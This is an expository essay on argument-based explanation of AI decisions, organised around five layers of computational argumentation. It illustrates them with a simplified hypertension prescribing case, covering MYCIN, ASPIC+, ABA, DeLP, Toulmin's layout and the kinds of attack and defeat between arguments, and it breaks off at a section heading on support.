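# The five layers of argument-based explanation for AI decisions: structure, relations, dialogue, assessment and rhetoric

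## What an argument-based explanation is, and the five layers

An argument-based explanation of a decision sets out the reasons for the decision, the reasons against it, and why one side prevails. The technique comes from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers represent reasons as arguments that a computer can build and compare. It fits most naturally with systems that decide by applying explicit rules, for instance a program that advises doctors on prescriptions. The person who receives the explanation is the explainee. (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, also count other machines as possible explainees.)

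Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, use a small prescribing case to show what such arguments look like. A patient has hypertension, that is, high blood pressure. There are three arguments:

- **A1:** The patient has hypertension, so prescribe diuretics (drugs that make the body shed salt and water).
- **A2:** The patient has hypertension, so prescribe betablockers (drugs that slow the heart).
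- **A3:** The patient has emphysema (a lung disease), which is a contraindication for betablockers, meaning a medical reason not to give them.

In this example, we assume that giving either treatment rules out giving the other, although doctors sometimes prescribe the two drugs together. The case is simplified for studying arguments and is not clinical guidance.

### Rules, exceptions and conflicts

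A rule-based system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules in machine-readable form. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. It can run forwards, from the known facts to what follows from them, or backwards, from a question to the facts that would settle it. A logic-based system has the same two parts, but its knowledge base consists of sentences in a formal logic, and its conclusions are whatever those sentences entail. The two kinds of system overlap, and programs in the language Prolog can count as both.

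The classic example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes one of MYCIN's rules: if an organism's gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and the organism is a coccus (a sphere), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is Neisseria. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

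Most useful rules have exceptions. Birds fly, so if we learn that Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but we should withdraw that conclusion if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin. This reasoning is defeasible, which means that the premises give good support to the conclusion but further information can still defeat it. Logicians call the logics that model it non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical deduction.

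One remedy is to write the exceptions into the rule, but this covers only the exceptions somebody thought of beforehand. Some of MYCIN's rules do this. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes one that treats a certain kind of rash as evidence for Neisseria. Leukemia can cause the same rash, so the rule also requires that the patient does not have leukemia, a condition Clancey calls a restriction clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives two reasons why the remedy does not work in general. Rules that list every exception become hopelessly cumbersome, and people know there are exceptions they have not yet met and may not be able to imagine. The passage is about laws of nature, but it applies at least as well to prescribing.

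Some exceptions also depend on what a rule is for. Another of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this knows to break the rule when an infection may kill the child, since the child's life matters more than the color of their teeth. Clancey points out that the reason for the rule appears nowhere in MYCIN's rules.

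Law has the same feature. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of some further circumstance. Judges must decide such claims on the facts the two parties choose to present, which are never complete.

Rules also conflict because different people wrote them for different purposes. Atkinson and colleagues note that medical guidelines go out of date, ignore local circumstances, and normally do not cover patients with more than one illness. A guideline on hypertension alone would be a poor guide to treating the patient who has both hypertension and emphysema.

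Some of these conflicts have a principled solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) lists several: a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds because it is more specific, a higher-ranking law overrides a lower one, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a rule from a reliable source may override one from a doubtful source. The standard example of a conflict without such a solution is Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and neither generalization is more specific than the other. A cautious reasoner therefore draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A bolder one treats each answer as a conclusion that a rational person may hold, which makes more sense when somebody has to act and needs to see the options.

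### How an argument differs from a printout of rules

The oldest way of explaining a rule-based decision is to print the rules that fired, meaning those whose conditions held and which the engine applied. Scott and colleagues thought this could be enough when the rules adequately show why the program acted as it did. In one MYCIN consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was working on. Three of the rule's conditions were already established: a negative gram stain, a rod-shaped organism, and an organism able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had not come from the hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY printed the next rule in the chain, which used the family to help identify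 the organism. The command HOW worked in the other direction, showing the rule that had established a condition or, for the gram stain, reminding the doctor that they had supplied it.

Čyras and colleagues call this a trace explanation and report that the main complaint against it is that it leaves out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. Clancey found a related gap when trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. WHY had only one meaning in the program, roughly "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" Students could not use it to learn why the rule was correct, because the knowledge base did not include the justification.

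Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021), in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, express the common view that explainability was easy in the early years of AI, when most systems were logic-based. They define explainability as tracking the steps that lead to a decision, and by that definition they are right, since MYCIN tracked its steps very well. But Clancey's students needed something other than a record of its steps, and Čyras and colleagues hold that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they work with symbols.

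An argument sometimes adds less to a trace than one might expect. MYCIN recorded which rules had succeeded and which had failed, and it stored the reason for each failure. A doctor could ask why it had ruled out streptococcus and learn what had blocked the relevant rules. If a MYCIN-style system handled the prescribing case, and its betablocker rule included the restriction clause "and the patient does not have emphysema", its trace could show that this clause was false. The doctor would then have most of the content of A3.

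The trace would still show emphysema only as a failed condition of one rule. In an argument-based explanation, emphysema is the ground of a separate argument. A doctor can question that argument directly, and it can count against any other treatment that relies on betablockers without anyone rewriting the rules for those treatments. The trace has a bigger gap when two rules both apply. A1 and A2 rest on the same fact, hypertension, so if the knowledge base contains only the two bare rules, neither has a false condition for the trace to show. Many rule engines settle such a clash with a built-in tie-breaker, such as firing the rule with the most conditions, and a list of the rules that fired then contains only the winner. An argument-based explanation also includes the losing argument and states what defeated it.

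It does not supply missing reasons, though. A3 as it stands gives no account of why emphysema rules out betablockers, just as the tetracycline rule gives no account of the teeth. A program can only build arguments from what somebody has put into its knowledge base. (Whether an argument for a decision amounts to an explanation of it is a further and disputed matter.)

The arguments also do not always come from the process that made the decision. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of argument-based explainable AI (XAI), separates intrinsic explanations from post-hoc ones. An explanation is intrinsic when the system itself decides by weighing arguments. It is post-hoc when someone constructs arguments afterwards for a system that works in another way. Some post-hoc explanations represent the original system completely. In one scheduling method, each possible assignment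 of a job to a machine corresponds to exactly one argument. Others only approximate the system, as with a recommender system whose arguments capture part of the arithmetic behind its predicted ratings. *Argumentative XAI* adds that these categories are not sharply divided and that some methods are hybrids.

### The five layers

*Toward Artificial Argumentation*, by Atkinson and eight co-authors, reviews the field of computational argument, including its uses in law, medicine and debating software. They thought the existing models too varied to fit one reference scheme, but they found five layers that could serve as "basic building blocks" for constructing a model of argument. They offered the layers for models of argument in general, not as a theory of explanation. A particular model may use only some of the layers and combine them in its own way.

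The structural layer concerns an argument's components and internal structure. The relational layer concerns how arguments bear on one another. One argument may conflict with another, support it, rank above it, or form part of it. Conflicts usually make it impossible to accept every argument at once, so the assessment layer supplies a formal method for deciding which ones to accept. Atkinson and colleagues call this only the most basic part of assessment. An agent usually wants to know what to believe or do, and several arguments may lead to the same conclusion, so assessment must also combine the verdicts on individual arguments into a verdict on the conclusion.

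The dialogical layer covers the exchange of arguments, normally between two or more parties, under rules that fix which moves each party may make. The parties may want to persuade, negotiate, deliberate or find something out. The rhetorical layer is about fitting arguments to an audience. For example, a politician who wants colleagues to vote for a tax rise might talk about investing in the future of the nation's children. This layer can be absent, as when a program neutrally builds arguments from a knowledge base. It can also affect the other four, since a speaker's aims may influence which arguments to build, when to use them, and how cautiously to assess them.

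Atkinson and colleagues warn that the boundaries between layers may blur, and earlier writers on legal argument drew the layers somewhat differently. Still, the scheme is useful for explanation because each layer corresponds to a question an explainee might ask.

| Layer | Its question about argument | The explainee's question | In the prescribing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How does one construct an argument? | From what does this follow? | What is the basis for prescribing diuretics? |
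| Relational | How do arguments relate to one another? | What speaks against it? | What are the reasons against each drug? |
| Assessment | How does one evaluate interacting arguments and draw conclusions? | Why does it prevail? | Why diuretics and not betablockers? |
| Dialogical | How do parties argue in a dialogue? | May I challenge it? | What if the doctor doubts the emphysema diagnosis? |
| Rhetorical | How does one fit arguments to an audience so that they persuade? | What does it mean for me? | What should the patient hear, and what should the doctor hear? |

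The table puts assessment before dialogue, reversing the article's order, because many dialogue games compute which arguments are acceptable. In *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025), for example, an exchange between two agents both determines and explains whether a formula is acceptable.

The explainee's questions are an addition to the original scheme, and research on explanation supports some of the pairings better than others. Čyras and colleagues sort explanations in automated reasoning into three groups by the questions they answer. The first group covers what led to an outcome and why, the second covers why the system did not reach a different outcome and what would happen with different information, and the third covers how to change the system to get a better result. The first two groups fit the structural, relational and assessment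 rows fairly well. In the survey of argumentative explanations, Čyras and colleagues list four forms used in practice that match the first four rows almost one to one: the internal structure of an argument, a part of the graph that links arguments, a set of arguments acceptable together, and a dialogue. They also list another form, a change to the arguments or their relations that would reverse the outcome, which belongs to no single layer.

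Two papers support pairing dialogue with challenge. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, hold that people must be able to challenge a machine's decisions as well as have them explained. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a formal model in which an explanation becomes an argument when its recipient disputes it, and an answer can prompt another why-question, whose explanation is nested inside the first. A printed explanation can list the counterarguments the system already holds, but it cannot take in a new one, such as a doctor's report that a recent scan shows healthy lungs.

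The rhetorical row fits least well. Atkinson and colleagues ask how to make arguments persuasive, but someone who asks "what does it mean for me?" may want to understand a decision without being persuaded to accept it. The survey of argumentative explanations treats the human side mostly as presentation, using natural language, pictures or conversation once the arguments are in place. A patient who has never heard the word "contraindication" needs that kind of help, but may also care about side effects or cost, which A1, A2 and A3 don't mention.

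## The structural layer: premises, inference rules and conclusions

An argument joins premises to a conclusion by one or more inference rules, but formal systems differ in how much of this structure they record. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, lists three layouts: a tree of inferences that starts from the premises, a sequence of steps like a textbook proof, and a pair containing only the premises and the conclusion. The choice affects explanation because a program cannot easily show a user what it has not recorded. The prescribing case is small enough to write out in several systems and compare.

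### Pairs in classical logic

The pair is the simplest layout. The tutorial *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, which uses the same prescribing case, defines a classical argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩. Φ is a set of formulas, the support, and α is a single formula, the claim. The pair must meet three conditions:

- Φ entails α, so α is true whenever everything in Φ is true.
- Φ is consistent.
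- Φ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of Φ entails α.

Without the consistency condition, there would be an argument for every sentence, because contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic. For example, if Sid both studies logic and does not study logic, it follows that Sid is the King of France. The minimality condition excludes irrelevant premises. An argument for carrying an umbrella can include the premises that rain is forecast and that a forecast of rain is a reason to carry one, but not the premise that Sid is happy.

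A2, the argument for betablockers, needs some care here. Hypertension alone does not entail a prescription, and the formula "if hypertension, then betablockers" is false of some patients, since a classical "if" has no exceptions. The tutorial's solution is to add a premise that the drug is acceptable for this patient. Write *h* for "the patient has hypertension", *e* for "the patient has emphysema", *b* for "prescribe betablockers" and *ok* for "betablockers are acceptable for this patient". A simplified version of A2 is then:

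⟨{h, ok, h ∧ ok → b}, b⟩

The support is consistent, and if we remove any of its three members, *b* no longer follows. A3 becomes ⟨{e, e → ¬ok}, ¬ok⟩, whose claim contradicts one of A2's premises.

A classical argument shows everything the claim depends on but leaves out the proof. The tutorial describes it as "indifferent to the proof used". The omission hardly matters with three premises, but with thirty the user would have to work out how the claim follows from them.

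Classical logic also produces arguments that nobody intended. It can use an implication backwards, so from *ok* and *e → ¬ok* it derives *¬e*. This amounts to arguing that the patient does not have emphysema because betablockers are acceptable for this patient. No doctor would accept this, since *ok* was only assumed because there was no evidence against it. Prakken reports a complaint that deductive treatments of "normally" tend to give counterintuitive results, and this looks like one of them. The tutorial also describes a weaker logic that avoids the problem by applying rules only forwards, but it loses some good arguments, such as the one that 77 is not a multiple of ten because multiples of ten are even and 77 is not.

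Classical logic also allows infinitely many arguments from a single premise. For example, "hypertension" entails "hypertension or gout" and "hypertension or a broken leg", and each of these is the claim of a separate argument.

### The three arguments in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ keeps the steps that lead from premises to conclusion. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, in which the user supplies the language, the premises and the rules. It is still used, for instance in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026).

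The framework has two kinds of rule. A strict rule, written with →, has a conclusion that must hold whenever its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, has a conclusion that normally holds but can give way to an exception or a stronger rule. There are also two kinds of premise. Axioms are certain, and nobody can attack them. Ordinary premises are uncertain and open to attack. For the prescribing case, let *h* and *e* be ordinary premises, let *d* stand for "prescribe diuretics", and take three defeasible rules:

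- **r1:** h ⇒ d (hypertension, so normally diuretics)
- **r2:** h ⇒ b (hypertension, so normally betablockers)
- **r3:** e ⇒ ¬r2 (emphysema, so normally r2 does not apply)

In the conclusion of r3, "r2" is a sentence meaning "rule r2 applies". *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) explains that defeasible rules have such names because the framework allows one rule to deny that another applies. Naming is optional, and Prakken notes that someone building a knowledge base may leave some rules unnamed to protect those steps from attack. If r2 had no name, a doctor could dispute the diagnosis or argue for the opposite conclusion, but could not object to the step from the diagnosis to r2's conclusion.

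The construction starts from the premises, each of which counts as a small argument for itself. This gives H = [h] and E = [e]. When there is an argument for every condition of a rule, the rule combines these arguments into a larger one for its conclusion. H satisfies the conditions of r1 and r2, which gives A1 and A2 respectively. E satisfies the condition of r3, which gives A3.

| Argument | Built as | Premises | Last rule | Conclusion | Sub-arguments |
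|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [H ⇒ d] | h | r1 | d: prescribe diuretics | H, A1 |
| A2 | [H ⇒ b] | h | r2 | b: prescribe betablockers | H, A2 |
| A3 | [E ⇒ ¬r2] | e | r3 | ¬r2: rule r2 does not apply | E, A3 |

By convention, every argument is a sub-argument of itself. The three prescribing arguments, H and E are the only five arguments this knowledge base yields. Each prescribing argument uses a defeasible rule and an uncertain premise, and either can be challenged. If *e* were an axiom, a doctor who doubted the emphysema diagnosis could not attack it.

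Writing the rules down also makes explicit some choices that are unclear in the English sentences. Rule r3 blocks only r2. Doctors also give betablockers for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), and if the knowledge base had a separate rule for that, emphysema would not block the angina argument. For emphysema to count against betablockers whatever the reason for giving them, the rule would have to be *e ⇒ ¬b* instead. The three rules also do not state that the two drugs exclude each other. That relation between A1 and A2 needs its own entry.

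ASPIC+ does not require minimality in the classical sense, although every premise in an argument must be used to derive the conclusion. Prakken's reason is that extra information can make a defeasible argument stronger. "Observations made in ideal circumstances are usually correct" is a better rule than "observations are usually correct", even though it needs an extra premise about the circumstances. Requiring the premises to be consistent is optional. An early version of the definition allowed arguments that go back forever without reaching a premise. Later work, including *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025), excludes them, so explanations built from these arguments have a starting point.

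### Assumptions and defeasible programs

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) puts all the uncertainty into the premises. According to *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, its basic ingredients are rules, assumptions and, for each assumption, a contrary, which is a sentence that counts against it. An ABA argument is a deduction tree with the conclusion at its root. Each step applies a rule, and every branch ends in an assumption or in a rule with no conditions, which is how ABA usually represents a fact.

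In ABA, A2 uses the rule "*b* if *h* and *ok*", the fact *h* and the assumption *ok*. The contrary of *ok* is "betablockers are contraindicated", which A3 derives from emphysema. ABA describes A2 as an argument for *b* supported by {ok}. The support omits hypertension because it lists only assumptions. A doctor can therefore see exactly which assumptions are open to objection, but cannot question the emphysema diagnosis unless somebody has entered it as an assumption. Modgil and Prakken treat ABA as a special case of ASPIC+ in which all the rules are strict and the premises are open to attack.

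Defeasible logic programming (DeLP), developed by García and Simari, puts the uncertainty into the rules. A program contains facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. An argument for a statement is a set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, derives the statement and produces no contradiction. The set must contain no unnecessary rules. In DeLP, A2 is ⟨{r2}, b⟩. This argument includes the generalization that might fail but not the patient's hypertension, which is one of the background facts. Basic DeLP has no names for rules, so A3 would have to use *e ⇒ ¬b* in place of r3.

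### Arguments that people supply

All these systems build arguments from stored rules. A doctor who objects during a consultation does it in ordinary language, usually without separating the facts from the rule. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout with six parts, which would divide A2 like this:

- **Claim:** prescribe betablockers.
- **Data:** the patient has hypertension.
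- **Warrant**, which licenses the step from data to claim: hypertension normally calls for betablockers.
- **Backing**, which gives the warrant its authority: clinical trials, for example.
- **Qualifier**, which shows how firmly to hold the claim: presumably.
- **Rebuttal**, which gives the circumstances in which the warrant fails: unless the patient has emphysema.

Prakken (2006), in *AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes*, suggests that the particular scheme may matter less than Toulmin's general point that parts of an argument with different roles face different tests. "All Dutch men are tall" and "All email addresses are personal data" have the same logical form. One short Dutchman refutes the first, but the second interprets a statute, so an opponent would cite a court ruling or a policy. In the prescribing case, a new blood pressure reading bears on *h* and a new clinical trial bears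 on r2.

ASPIC+ has no special place for backing. An argument can conclude that r2 does not apply, but it cannot have r2 itself as its conclusion, because rules are not sentences in the language used for conclusions. One way round this, found in Prakken's 2006 article, is to turn the rule into a premise. "If hypertension, then usually betablockers" becomes an ordinary sentence, and the argument applies a single general inference rule: from P and "if P then usually Q", presumably Q. The sentence about hypertension can then be the conclusion of a further argument, perhaps from a clinical guideline. A program built this way could show Clancey's medical students why a rule was correct, if somebody had entered the reasons.

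Argumentation schemes are a second structure for arguments in ordinary language. A scheme is a stereotyped pattern of reasoning with critical questions for testing it. One well-known scheme is argument from expert opinion: person E says that P, E is an expert on P, therefore P. Douglas Walton described many schemes, and Atkinson and colleagues mention them as an option for interactive systems that take arguments from their users.

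*Dialectical Argumentation With Argumentation Schemes* (Verheij, 2002) finds that critical questions play four roles. Suppose the evidence for emphysema is a lung specialist's report.

- Some questions test the premises: did the specialist really say this?
- Some point to exceptions: did the specialist make a mistake?
- Some concern the conditions for using the scheme at all: is the report recent enough to rely on?
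- Some look for other arguments about the same conclusion: do other doctors disagree?

Verheij observes that questions about premises and about other arguments make sense for any scheme. A program could therefore generate them, but somebody has to write the exceptions and conditions for each scheme.

Prakken's article treats a scheme as a defeasible rule. This adds a step to A3, because emphysema becomes a conclusion from the specialist's report instead of a premise, and r3 leads from that conclusion to "r2 does not apply". An unfavorable answer to a question about exceptions becomes a counterargument. Schemes do not fit formal rules perfectly, though. Verheij points out that in Walton's schemes the same letter can stand for slightly different propositions in the premise and the conclusion, and that using the schemes well takes a competent speaker, since filling in the blanks is not always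 enough.

### What a user can inspect

The structural layer shows what a conclusion follows from, in a derivation that a user can check one step at a time. In the longer version of A3, a doctor who asks why r2 does not apply sees emphysema and r3. If the doctor then asks about the emphysema, they see the report, the specialist's qualifications and the expert-opinion scheme. At each step the doctor can see whether the rule is strict or defeasible and whether the premises are open to doubt.

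A doctor could likewise work down from a conclusion towards the original data by repeating MYCIN's HOW command. An ASPIC+ argument also specifies which steps can fail, and it can be about another argument's rule, as A3 is.

MYCIN's WHY command explained why the program was asking a question. An argument cannot do this because it exists only once its premises are in place. A system that explains itself only by arguments would therefore be worse than MYCIN in this respect, since it could not explain why it asks whether the patient smokes. Some later expert systems gave what Čyras and colleagues call strategic explanations, which display the system's problem-solving strategy. Arguments leave out this strategy too, since two programs that search their rules in different orders can both arrive at A1.

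*Before and after Dung*, a history of argumentation in AI and law, reports that people found the explanations stilted when legal programs adopted MYCIN's style. Lutomski, Marshall and Storrs independently proposed arranging the explanations in Toulmin's layout. Others later found a general way to present the output of logic programs in this layout, and someone even applied it to a neural network. The layout made the output more agreeable to lawyers, but all these arguments were post-hoc, so a Toulmin argument is not evidence that a neural network reasoned that way.

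An explanation can also leave out the rules and list only the facts responsible for a decision. An implicant, one of the methods in Čyras and colleagues' survey, is a set of facts sufficient for the outcome, and explanations generally use the smallest such sets. This works badly in the prescribing case, because hypertension is the fact responsible for recommending both diuretics and betablockers, so two incompatible recommendations get the same explanation. A specialist who knows the rules may need nothing more, but most patients would. A related method, axiom pinpointing, finds a minimal set of stored statements that entails the result. Because this set can include general statements as well as facts, it is close to the support of a classical argument, which also omits the proof.

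### An unstated premise

People often leave premises out. Suppose a colleague tells the doctor, "The patient has emphysema, so no betablockers." In classical logic this is not an argument, because *e* does not entail *¬b*. In ASPIC+ it is an argument only if the knowledge base contains a suitable rule, such as *e ⇒ ¬b*. A program that builds its own arguments therefore needs the link between emphysema and avoiding betablockers, but it may not display it. ASPIC+ represents this link as a rule rather than a premise, so a user who asks only for the premises of A3 will see only "emphysema".

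The missing premise is often that no exception applies. Prakken, in *Logics of Argumentation and the Law*, gives an example from the Dutch civil code, under which persons can perform legal acts, such as selling their property, unless the law provides otherwise. John argues that he is a person and can therefore perform legal acts. His full argument has another premise, that the law does not provide otherwise. John's father replies that John is a minor and lacks the consent that minors need. This contradicts the second premise, which John would be most likely to leave out in conversation.

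Deciding how many such premises to include is harder. If I conclude that John was in the park because I saw him there, I am assuming that my senses were working normally, that it was not his twin, and so on. The classical version of A2 combines all such assumptions into the single premise *ok*. ASPIC+ leaves them implicit in the defeasible arrow, and Prakken's course reader defends this partly by arguing that it matches how people jump to conclusions. I think *ok* is slightly better as an explanation, because it at least reminds the user that there is an assumption. But a doctor can't tell from either version which exceptions the program has checked for.

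When a person supplied the argument, someone has to reconstruct the missing premise, and more than one may fit. The colleague may be thinking that betablockers can narrow the airways, that they would work against the patient's inhaler, or that the hospital's guideline forbids them. These call for different replies, since a betablocker that acts mainly on the heart may ease the worry about the airways but is still forbidden if the guideline rules out the whole class. A program that guesses the premise may answer an argument the colleague never made, so it would do better to ask.

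### A derivation too long to read

Real rules have more conditions than r1 to r3. *Law and Logic* (Prakken and Sartor, 2015) reproduces a rule from a well-known translation of the British Nationality Act into a logic program. Under this rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK, they were born on a certain date, that date is on or after the day the act took effect, and they have a parent who qualifies on that date. Further rules determine when these conditions hold. If the parent qualifies by being a British citizen, the parent's citizenship must also be derived, possibly by the same rule.

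Such trees grow quickly. If every rule has three conditions and every branch is five rules deep, the full tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 rule applications and 3⁵ = 243 premises at the ends of its branches. No applicant will read a tree that size. The classical pair would be worse, because it would list up to 243 facts, plus the rules, without showing how they fit together.

The tree can at least be collapsed. Modgil and Prakken use a shorthand that replaces a sub-argument with its name, so a long argument looks like a single step from a few named parts. A program could do the same on screen and open a part only when the user asks for it, roughly as HOW did. It could also draw a repeated fact once and connect it to every step that uses it. Both methods make the derivation easier to navigate, but a user who wants to check all of it still has to go through 121 steps.

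To show less, the program has to leave something out. One possibility is to hide the axioms and the strict steps, since nobody can dispute them, and to display only the uncertain premises and defeasible rules. ABA and DeLP already point in this direction. It would suit a lawyer who knows the nationality rules and wants to find the weak point in a case. It would suit the applicant much less, because someone who does not know the law may need the strict steps most. (Shortening an explanation also depends on which objections are live, and an argument on its own contains no record of its opponents.)

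## The relational layer: attack, support and preference

A doctor who disagrees with an argument for beta blockers can dispute the facts it starts from, the prescription it ends with, or the step between them. The relational layer distinguishes these objections, which call for different replies.

### Three kinds of attack

In ASPIC+, one argument attacks another when its conclusion contradicts something uncertain in the other. There are three kinds of attack:

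- **Undermining:** the conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise.
- **Rebutting:** the conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule.
- **Undercutting:** the conclusion denies that a defeasible rule applies, so the attack hits the inference step.

An attack can target any sub-argument, so a longer argument has more places to attack. Strict steps, like axioms, cannot be attacked, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict step has to attack something the step relies on.

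*Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, gives an example with all three kinds of attack. Someone stole Mary's bike, and John later bought it. John argues that he is the owner because he bought it. Mary's side can rebut this by arguing that she is the owner because she owned the bike originally. Her side can also undercut John's argument by accepting that he bought the bike but claiming that he did not buy it in good faith, so the purchase did not make him the owner. The evidence of bad faith is that he paid only €20, and John undermines that argument by replying that he paid €25.

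Toulmin's term "rebuttal" can cause confusion. It means an exception to the warrant, so Bench-Capon and colleagues relate it to undercutting rather than rebutting.

In the prescribing case, A3 undercuts A2, because A3's conclusion is that rule r2 does not apply. A1 and A2 rebut each other once an entry in the knowledge base makes the two drugs incompatible. This entry can be written as two strict rules, *d → ¬b* and *b → ¬d*, which extend A1 and A2 into two longer arguments, and the attacks then come from those longer arguments. It is simpler to declare *d* and *b* contradictory, which Modgil and Prakken allow for any two sentences, so that A1 and A2 attack each other directly.

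Now add a fourth argument. Let *m* be the ordinary premise that the emphysema entry came from another patient's file, and add a rule:

- **r4:** m ⇒ ¬e (the entry came from another patient's file, so normally this patient does not have emphysema)

**A4** applies r4 to *m* and concludes *¬e*, so it undermines A3. The rule has to be defeasible, because a clerical mistake does not prove that the patient's lungs are healthy. A3 takes *e* as a premise, so it has no inference from the file to the emphysema that A4 could undercut. If the knowledge base had derived *e* from the file entry, undercutting that step would represent the mistake more accurately, because the mistake arguably only removes a reason for believing in the emphysema.

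The kind of attack therefore depends partly on how the knowledge base is written. In the classical version of the example, A2 has the premise that betablockers are acceptable for this patient, and A3 undermines that premise.

An argument can attack another only through its final conclusion. E, the bare premise that the patient has emphysema, rebuts A4. A3 contains E but does not attack A4, because A3's final conclusion is about rule r2. Modgil and Prakken give a practical reason for this restriction. Without it, every further conclusion drawn from the emphysema would produce another attack on A4, and full classical logic would allow infinitely many of them.

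### From attack to defeat

An attack is a conflict, and a defeat is an attack that succeeds. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken define an undermining or rebutting attack as successful unless its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, and an undercutting attack as always successful.

Undercuts are treated this way because they already express a preference for not drawing the inference. In the standard example, from the philosopher John Pollock, an object looks red, so presumably it is red, but then we learn that a red light is shining on it. The light is no evidence that the object has some other color, but it means that looking red is no longer a good reason to think the object is red, however reliable our eyes normally are. Similarly, A3 defeats A2 however good the clinical trial behind r2 is. If r3 had been *e ⇒ ¬b*, the conflict would be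 a rebuttal and the quality of the trial would matter.

When neither argument is stronger, a mutual attack becomes a mutual defeat. Prakken describes a dispute in which John's brother testifies that their mother consented to a transaction and the mother testifies that she never did. A court with no reason to trust one witness over the other has to conclude that each argument defeats the other. A1 and A2 also defeat each other if nobody has ranked r1 and r2. If r1 ranks higher, A1 defeats A2 but not vice versa.

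An attacking argument is compared with the part of the argument it attacks. A4 attacks A3 at its premise E, so the test is whether A4 is weaker than E, regardless of how strong A3 is as a whole. Some earlier frameworks compared whole arguments instead. Modgil and Prakken report that this can lead to accepting an argument without accepting its sub-arguments, or to accepting contradictory conclusions.

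ASPIC+ does not prescribe where the strengths come from. They might reflect the reliability of witnesses, the rank of a law, or how an audience orders its values. Often, though, a knowledge base ranks only individual rules and premises, and something has to turn these rankings into a ranking of arguments. Modgil and Prakken give two methods:

- The **last-link** ordering compares the last defeasible rules in the two arguments. It looks at the premises only if neither argument has a defeasible rule.
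- The **weakest-link** ordering compares all the uncertain premises and all the defeasible rules, and an argument is only as good as its weakest part.

The last-link and weakest-link orderings can give opposite answers. Suppose someone is snoring in a university library. Snoring is normally misbehavior, and the library normally denies access to people who misbehave. But the snorer is a professor, and the library normally does not deny access to professors. Suppose also that the rule about denying access is the strongest, the rule about professors is second, and the rule about snoring is the weakest, and that it is less certain that the person snored than that they are a professor. The last-link ordering compares only the two rules about access, so the professor has to leave. The professor can stay under the weakest-link ordering, which also takes into account the less certain premise and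 the weaker rule about snoring.

Some writers prefer the last-link answer here because the conflict is between two regulations about access. Another example has the same structure and rankings but uses generalizations about people instead of regulations. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots probably like whisky, but this person is also a fitness lover, and fitness lovers probably don't like whisky. In this case the weakest-link answer seems right, since doubt about an early step should carry over to the conclusion.

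Prescribing mixes the two kinds of reasoning. Whether the patient has emphysema is a question of fact, while deciding what to prescribe is closer to applying a regulation. Suppose a blurred scan suggests emphysema, and the contraindication is written as the rebutting rule *e ⇒ ¬b*, which ranks above r2. Under the last-link ordering, the contraindication would win however blurred the scan was, while under the weakest-link ordering it could lose because the evidence was poor, even if the danger was serious. Neither ordering weighs the quality of the scan against the severity of the harm, as a doctor would probably want to do.

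Neither method gives a sensible result for A4 either. Under the last-link ordering, an argument without defeasible rules always beats one that has them. E is a bare premise, so it would beat A4, and the attack on A3 would fail however good the evidence of a mix-up. Under the weakest-link ordering, E defeats A4 even if A4's premise is more reliable, though A4 then defeats E too. Making r4 strict would solve the problem, but r4 would then be false, since a patient whose file contains someone else's entry may still have emphysema.

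Fortunately, ASPIC+ also accepts a ranking of the arguments themselves. Suppose the hospital has matched the entry to another patient's number, and let A4 therefore be stronger than E. The defeat then runs one way. (A4 also defeats E itself, for the same reason.)

| Attack | Kind | Where it hits | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 on A2 | Rebutting | The conclusion *b* | Yes, unless A2 is stronger |
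| A2 on A1 | Rebutting | The conclusion *d* | Yes, unless A1 is stronger |
| A3 on A2 | Undercutting | The step that uses r2 | Yes, always |
| A4 on A3 | Undermining | The premise *e* | Yes, because A4 is stronger than E |
| E on A4 | Rebutting | The conclusion *¬e* | No, because A4 is stronger than E |

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* still uses the same three attacks and the same notion of defeat, so this part of the theory is fairly settled, unlike the treatment of support.

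### Three readings of support

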